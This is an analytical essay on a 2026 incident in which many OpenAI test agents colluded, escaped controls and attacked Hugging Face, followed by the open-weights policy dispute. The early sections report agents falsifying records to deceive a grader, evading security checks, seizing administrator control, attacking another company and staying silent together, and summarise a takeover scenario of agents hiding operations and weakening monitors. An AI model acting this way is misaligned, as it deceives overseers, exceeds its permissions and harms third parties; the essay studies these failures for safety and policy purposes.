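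Wijk and colleagues found that the agents falsified parts of their records in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and fairly obvious tests. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the grader and seldom thought about deceiving people. The agents also often looked for ways around automated security checks.

The investigation has serious limits. It lasted six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say the report notes any omission important to their conclusions. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators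 couldn't rule out that the assistants had lied to them.

The broad findings are still credible, because there are many messages and transcripts and OpenAI's account matches on the main events. The counts of motives and of agents that considered telling a human are less reliable. Hugging Face's approach was better in this respect, because it studied the attackers with a model from a different developer.

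### A good owner without control

If LeCun's "good AIs" are the ones with good owners, OpenAI's agents were good AIs. OpenAI did not want to attack Hugging Face and was running the test to make its models safer. The intrusion is therefore strong evidence against assuming that AIs do what their owners intend.

It is less clear how far this applies to other AIs. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be extremely persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without its usual safeguards. OpenAI says the systems that guard its public products would have recognized the behavior as unsafe. That is plausible, but a defender might have to turn off some of the same safeguards because, as Hugging Face discovered, an AI that refuses to handle attack code is of little use in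 investigating an attack.

The event also weakens the assumption that a closed laboratory will use the control it has. OpenAI had warnings well before July 8:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.
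- On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw they found and resumed the tests two days later.

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about different activity on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, the two companies realized that they were looking at the same attackers, whom Hugging Face had shut out a week earlier.

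OpenAI's control over the model was valuable once the company understood what had happened. OpenAI blocked the test on July 20, stopped all use of the prototype on July 25, and could give outside investigators the agents' reasoning. If a stranger had run the same agents on a downloaded model, investigators might have had no transcripts.

### Twelve hundred agents and no informer

The intrusion also counted against the premise that good AIs will not join bad ones. It met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. The agents came from one developer, mostly ran on one model, had the same goal and could talk for days. Many were inclined to help their peers, perhaps partly because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate, so their cooperation did not require the kind of subtle bargain Yudkowsky imagined.

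The dissenters' failure to tell a human is more troubling than the number of agents that joined. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of telling a human, the chance that none would do so would have been 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was much lower than 1% or the agents tended to stay silent together. In both cases, having many agents that could report one another provided almost no protection.

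Developers could give every agent a direct way to report to a person and train it to do so. This would take little effort to try, and it might well have helped here, because some of these agents wrote that they saw no way to report.

The intrusion did not test how AIs from different developers would behave together. GLM-5.2 was the only model from another developer known to have played a part, and it read a record of the attack but did not interact with the attackers. Nobody knows whether agents running on GLM-5.2 would have joined the message board, ignored it or reported it.

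### Cotra's warning

The intrusion barely tested the premise that no AI gets so far ahead that the others cannot resist it. OpenAI's prototype was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents were trying to get a passing grade, not to survive, hide from people or take permanent control of anything. Hugging Face could shut them out with ordinary measures such as canceling passwords. Such measures might not stop a rogue AI more capable than every defender.

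Ajeya Cotra thinks such an opponent may not be far away. In a personal commentary on the investigation, Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the takeover Cotra described, agents inside an AI company would set up a hidden operation on its computers, weaken the systems meant to find it, and draw in each new and more capable model, while the company handed over more of its work to AI. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by the end of February 2027.

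"More than half the distance" is an impression, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. Seeking a better grade is also very different from wanting lasting control. But one event in OpenAI's account makes part of the scenario easier to believe. On July 19, agents that had not taken part in the original attack, running on a different internal model, found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the same internal service.

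Cotra also worried that the next case might be harder to see. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra thought they could easily have made more if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a grader. If so, the number of known incidents may become a poor measure of how often AIs work together.

### Delangue's case for open models

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the opposite lesson. He told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine an attack while it is under way, and that open models let his company work "without asking anyone's permission". He argued that attackers already use agents that ignore safety rules, and that publishing models is the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the refusals did happen.

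Delangue also said that Hugging Face had probably caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved, which made it easier to defeat. Nobody knew then that the agents were OpenAI's, and it turned out that no human had ordered the attack. He later blamed engineering mistakes and called OpenAI "good partners", according to Quartz (2026). Engineering mistakes explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company. The Next Web reports that he also wants companies to be required to disclose any cyberattack by their AI agents and to be held accountable for it.

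The intrusion is good but limited evidence for the sixth premise, that published weights help defenders in ways controlled access could not. With an open model, Hugging Face gained a few days and kept its secrets in-house. But the comparison is with ordinary commercial access, not with trusted access, in which a closed developer approves a defender in advance and relaxes its filters. Trusted access might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen passwords to another company's servers unless the developer let it run the model on its own servers.

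The event also has little bearing on how much published weights help attackers, because OpenAI's agents ran on models that nobody could download. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it thought the attacker might be using either a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model that had no safeguards.

Hugging Face's official advice was more modest than its chief executive's. The company told others to choose and test in advance a capable model that they could run on their own computers. It added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

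## Whether defenders need open weights: the policy dispute of 2026

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion while officials in Washington were deciding what to do about Chinese open-weight models. Until then, American policy had mostly favored openness. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president, recommended monitoring open-weight models for signs of danger instead of restricting them. The report's *Geopolitical Considerations* section warned that rival countries could use American models to strengthen their armies, but also said that openness could improve cooperation with allies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish weights. Then, in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American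 ones at a fraction of the cost. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) cites an Axios report of July 20 that the administration was considering banning the leading Chinese models.

The dispute that followed was largely about the sixth premise of the good-AI argument, that published weights help defenders more than attackers, and in ways controlled access could not.

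### The open letter

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed the open letter that Microsoft published. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models with capabilities comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use, and that open models make those capabilities available to more people.

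This is a good argument for giving defenders access, but a hospital that rents a closed model also has access. The case for publishing the weights therefore has to rest on the letter's other claims. One is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and another is that if everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They acknowledge in the letter that nobody can withdraw a published model. A government that waits for demonstrated harm can therefore act only on models released after the one that caused it.

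The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes nearly the opposite rule, that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Much of the dispute is about which side has to prove its case. Because the evidence is unsettled, the letter's rule would permit most releases, while the Centre's would stop many of them.

Like many advocates, the signatories appeal to the success of open-source software. *Free is good* (Secrets of OPM, 2026), an October essay on the blog of the US government's personnel office, makes the same comparison at greater length. It quotes the programmers' maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and adds that nobody can secure what they can't inspect. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* replies that users can easily remove an open-weight model's guardrails,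 and that nobody can recall the model.

The reply is stronger than the comparison with open-source software. Repairing a flaw in such software protects the honest users who install the repair. If a researcher finds that a published model will help somebody build a weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people who want the weapon will keep the old one. Inspection does help honest users check their own models for back doors and hidden biases.

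The letter's only specific example of a threat is hacking. It doesn't mention biological weapons, where defenders may benefit much less from having AI comparable to the attackers'.

### Nvidia's alliance

Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched a coalition to develop open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists more than 100 partners and argues that defenders need powerful open models they can run themselves, because closed models refused to help Hugging Face. The announcement credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, although Hugging Face credited the model only with analyzing it.

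NVIDIA also argues that keeping weights closed does not stop determined attackers. That is probably true of a foreign intelligence agency, but less true of opportunists, whom closed weights delay most.

The alliance's first projects are easier to defend than its argument. IBM and Red Hat are contributing digitally signed patches, Hewlett Packard Enterprise is contributing a way to verify AI agents' identities, and Hugging Face is contributing a file format that stops a downloaded model from running hidden code. Most of these tools would protect people whether an agent's model was open or closed, and none requires anyone to publish a model that is good at hacking.

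Nvidia calls on policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A model that finds flaws is usually both.

The companies' businesses help explain their positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia profits from any model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold. Nvidia has also acquired Hugging Face, according to *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November essay in the Journal of Democracy by Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation.

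OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend. Although both sell mostly closed models, signing did not clearly go against their interests, because the letter did not ask them to publish anything. Neither company is on the alliance's list of partners, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17 about open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models. None of this refutes the letter, but the number of signatures is weak evidence about safety, because most of the signatories would benefit from cheap, plentiful models even if attackers benefited more.

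### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In the company's July 27 statement, Dario Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control.

Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, whether or not it published the model. He thought the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services. This is also a problem for the good-AI argument, because open models elsewhere don't help much if the strongest AI is secret.

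His second fear was misuse and misalignment, which he thought open weights might make worse. But he argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are rarely the ones committing crimes.

Instead of a ban, Amodei asked for three measures: keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

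The statement leaves out what should happen when an open model fails a mandatory test. The developer of a closed model can add filters or limit who uses it. If no safeguard survives once people have the weights, the developer of an open model can only withhold it. Mandatory testing could therefore stop the release of the most capable open models without a general ban on open weights. Amodei mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer, and if those worked, more models could pass.

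Anthropic has as much at stake as Nvidia. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, so his opposition to one counts against that charge, although his other proposals would still slow Anthropic's cheapest rivals.

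### Five options compared

The public argument was often about being for or against open weights, but developers and governments have more choices than that.

| Option | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | The model at once, on their own computers | The model at once, without lasting safeguards | Nobody can undo it |
| Delayed release | A head start for some, then the model for everyone | The model after the delay | Other defenders have to wait |
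| Trusted access | The model with fewer refusals, if the developer approves them | Whatever access they can steal | The developer decides who counts as a defender |
| Testing before release | Knowledge of what the model can do | Any dangerous ability that the tests miss | Time, and a hard decision about models that fail |
| Ban on domestic use | Nothing | Almost no loss, since they can ignore it | Honest users lose cheap models they control |

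An example shows when the first three options protect people. Suppose 1,000 organizations depend on flawed software, and each needs three months to repair it after getting a new model. Suppose also that another developer will publish an equally good model after six months whatever happens. An organization is exposed in any month when attackers have such a model and the organization's repairs are unfinished. The table gives the total exposed months for all 1,000 organizations.

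| Policy | Attackers wait for a published model | Attackers steal the model after one month |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 organizations first, everyone after two months | 2,800 | 3,800 |
| Trusted access for 100, no release | 2,700 | 7,400 |
| Trusted access for 900, no release | 300 | 2,600 |

If attackers have to wait, immediate release is the worst policy, but a small program is hardly better. The 900 organizations outside the program get a model at the same time as the attackers, so they are still exposed for three months. If attackers steal the model early, a small program is by far the worst policy, because those 900 organizations face the attackers for eight months. Advocates of openness have this second case in mind. But a program that reaches most defenders is the best policy in both cases.

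The example is somewhat unfair to trusted access. It treats theft by one spy agency as equal to publication for every criminal in the world. It also leaves out that a few software companies can fix flaws for millions of users, so a developer that chooses its partners well can protect far more than a tenth of the public. However, nobody has yet run a trusted-access program that reaches 90% of defenders.

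A delay ends on a date the developer chooses, while trusted access can continue for as long as the developer wants. In practice the difference may be smaller, because another company's release can effectively end the advantage of trusted access. The head start Anthropic gave Glasswing's partners lost much of its value when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

Testing helps a developer choose among the other options. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain how testing would have to differ for open models. The framework comes from Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI, so its advice has some credibility with developers who publish weights. While a closed model needs to be safe as the developer runs it, an open model needs to be safe even after a skilled person has retrained it to do the most harm, so testers should try that retraining themselves.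 Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

They also say that ordinary users may not know how to remove the safeguards, but a professional team can do so once and publish the result for everyone else to download. Safeguards therefore deter casual misuse only until someone does this.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model with ordinary precautions. For a yellow-zone model, it can choose a staged release, approved downloads or access for selected researchers. It should suspend the release of a red-zone model. They cite GLM-5.3 as a staged release, but outside testers found weak safeguards, which suggests that the stages did not solve the problem.

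Government tests have so far come too late to block a release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. If a test of that length had come before publication and the model had passed, honest users would have lost little by waiting.

A ban on using Chinese models would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 but would not have stopped criminals. A ban on publishing American models would keep new weights from attackers only until a foreign developer matched them. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that countries wanting their own AI would then build on Chinese models, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* considers restrictions the greatest threat to the country's lead. Both arguments concern national influence, so their strength doesn't depend on whether open models help defenders.

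### What running the model yourself adds

If a developer had already approved Hugging Face's security team for trusted access, it could have relaxed the filters for them, and Hugging Face might not have needed to turn to GLM-5.2. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues for giving verified defenders this kind of access. He discloses that his company sells AI software to military commands. He complains that attackers use whatever works, while defenders must go through authorization, procurement and audit.

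Ondrejka concedes that intruders steal credentials, so verified access would not remove the danger. Suppose a developer approves 500 organizations, and each has a 1% chance per year of having its access stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is more than 99%, and the expected number is five. But if the developer notices and closes each stolen account within two weeks, five thefts give attackers at most ten weeks of access in total, whereas publishing the weights gives them access permanently.

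To keep attack data in-house as well, approved defenders would have to download the model, and then each theft would be permanent too. At the same 1% rate, a copy would be stolen from one of 500 organizations about once every ten weeks, so the model would probably be stolen within weeks. Better security could lower the rate, but giving approved defenders more of the benefits of open weights would also bring more of the same risk.

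Local control also protects a defender from being cut off. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. A security team that relied on either model would have lost it for almost three weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that such restrictions made open models more attractive. The personnel office's essay also warns that three or four providers are points of failure, "whether technical, commercial, or political".

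A defender can get much of this insurance from an older or smaller open model. In the same essay, Secrets of OPM observes that most organizations need AI for narrow jobs, such as summarizing contracts, and that a small model running on their own computers is often safer for these. That is a good reason to keep such models available, but hardly anyone proposes banning them. The case for publishing the most capable models depends on jobs that weaker ones can't do.

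Gladstein's essay in the Journal of Democracy describes the people whom trusted access would serve worst. A dissident planning a protest can't safely send her plans to a company that may have to answer a government's request for data. Many people under authoritarian rule also lack the bank card needed for a subscription. A vetting program would add to these problems by asking the dissident to identify herself.

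This is a stronger argument for local control than anything in the July letter, but it does less to support publishing every model, because drafting plans and building apps don't require the best hacking ability. Gladstein also admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants activists need. Publishing a very large model helps a dissident only if she or a friend she trusts has a computer that can run it.

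### The cryptography findings

A dispute in December 2026 concerned weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. Two closed laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had found the weaknesses and told the US government about them, but had already decided to withhold them from the public. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026) says that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause that research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

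The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, announced no pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Like advocates of open weights, she expects secrecy to be temporary, but her argument leads to a different policy because researchers can tell an encryption system's maintainers about a weakness without giving everyone a model that can find the next one.

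Replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, while open-weight models are months behind closed ones at hacking. If the lag is the same in cryptography, defenders would have too little time to finish the replacement even if the findings were kept perfectly secret. That is a reason to start telling defenders about the weaknesses early, and to wait until they have made considerable progress before publishing a model that can rediscover those weaknesses. Whether the NSA's request would help depends mostly on whether researchers elsewhere are close to the same results, which outsiders can't judge while the findings are secret.

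### Which positions deal with rogue AI

Most positions in the dispute are about misuse. The letter is about attackers and defenders, and its signatories come closest to discussing misalignment when they say closed models can fail in hidden ways. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a November paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, examines the spread of open-source AI to malicious non-state groups and argues that policy has not kept pace. The personnel office's essay recommends inspecting models, which might reveal a misaligned one, but the attackers it describes are people. Gladstein is concerned with governments that abuse their power.

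Nvidia's alliance took its main example from an attack that AIs carried out without human direction, but drew a lesson about human attackers. The alliance's tools are more relevant to rogue AI than its argument is. An agent is easier to stop if other systems can check its identity and permissions, even if its owner has lost control of it, as long as it can't steal another agent's identity.

Amodei's proposal deals with rogue AI most directly because it includes tests for alignment as well as for hacking and biology. It would work only as well as those tests, and a sufficiently capable model might recognize when it is being tested.

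Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open weights make worse because they found no substantial evidence that publication increases it. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Incidents so far give their position some support. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed laboratory, and Ondrejka notes that Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests.

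That record is little evidence of what happens once open models are as capable. OpenAI could stop every copy of its prototype, but a careless person who ran the same agents on downloaded weights could stop only their own copies. Tse and colleagues also list two accidents that publishing weights makes more likely. Well-meant retraining can weaken a model's alignment, and a flaw in a popular base model can spread to everything people build on it. Either could help produce a rogue AI, so the exclusion looks premature.

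Perrigo reports that safety advocates saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning of what may follow when open models catch up. Advocates of openness can answer that outside researchers will have studied those models closely by then. The two sides could test this by checking whether research on one generation of open models makes the next easier to control.

### What governments had decided by December 2026

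As of December, the United States had no general ban on open-weight models. In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

Congress concentrated on the government's own computers. The defense bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days, according to Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two broader proposals from the autumn. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, with exceptions for security research. A section of the Senate's new defense bill would extend the Pentagon's ban to more Chinese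 developers and to models derived from theirs. Both proposals would protect agencies from hidden flaws in foreign models but would not make those models harder for attackers to download.

On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report comparing Chinese models to the cheap Huawei equipment that American networks later spent billions of dollars removing. Its first recommendations are to build a competitive American alternative and find out which models organizations are running. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026).

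The administration acted more forcefully on computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports a new Commerce Department rule in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says limits on overseas data centers and American laboratories' measures against distillation were delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. These measures are close to what Amodei had asked for. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

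Slowing open-weight developers gives defenders more time without banning any downloads. If repairs take three months and defenders find flaws at a steady rate, lengthening the open-weight lag from four months to eight would raise the share of flaws they fix in time from 25% to about 63%. Only defenders with access to the closed models would benefit, while those who depend on open models would wait longer for better ones.

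An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary testing framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, although the Lawfare article on the licensing system argues that the government's interventions amount to one in practice. A voluntary American framework is unlikely to reach the Chinese developers who publish the strongest open models. The European Union's AI Act is formally stricter, since it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open ones, to evaluate them.

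China has more direct power over those developers. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must not have considered them an unacceptable risk. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that open weights give China a hedge against American limits on computing power.

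On October 16, however, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. The rules would cover models sent abroad to run on local computers, but not remote access through a Chinese company's service. Technology that developers had already made public would be exempt.

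AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If the final rules treat first publishing a capable model as an export, Z.ai might need permission to publish a successor to GLM-5.3, but it could still sell access to the model worldwide. Foreign defenders would then depend on a closed Chinese service, which most would trust even less than a closed American one.
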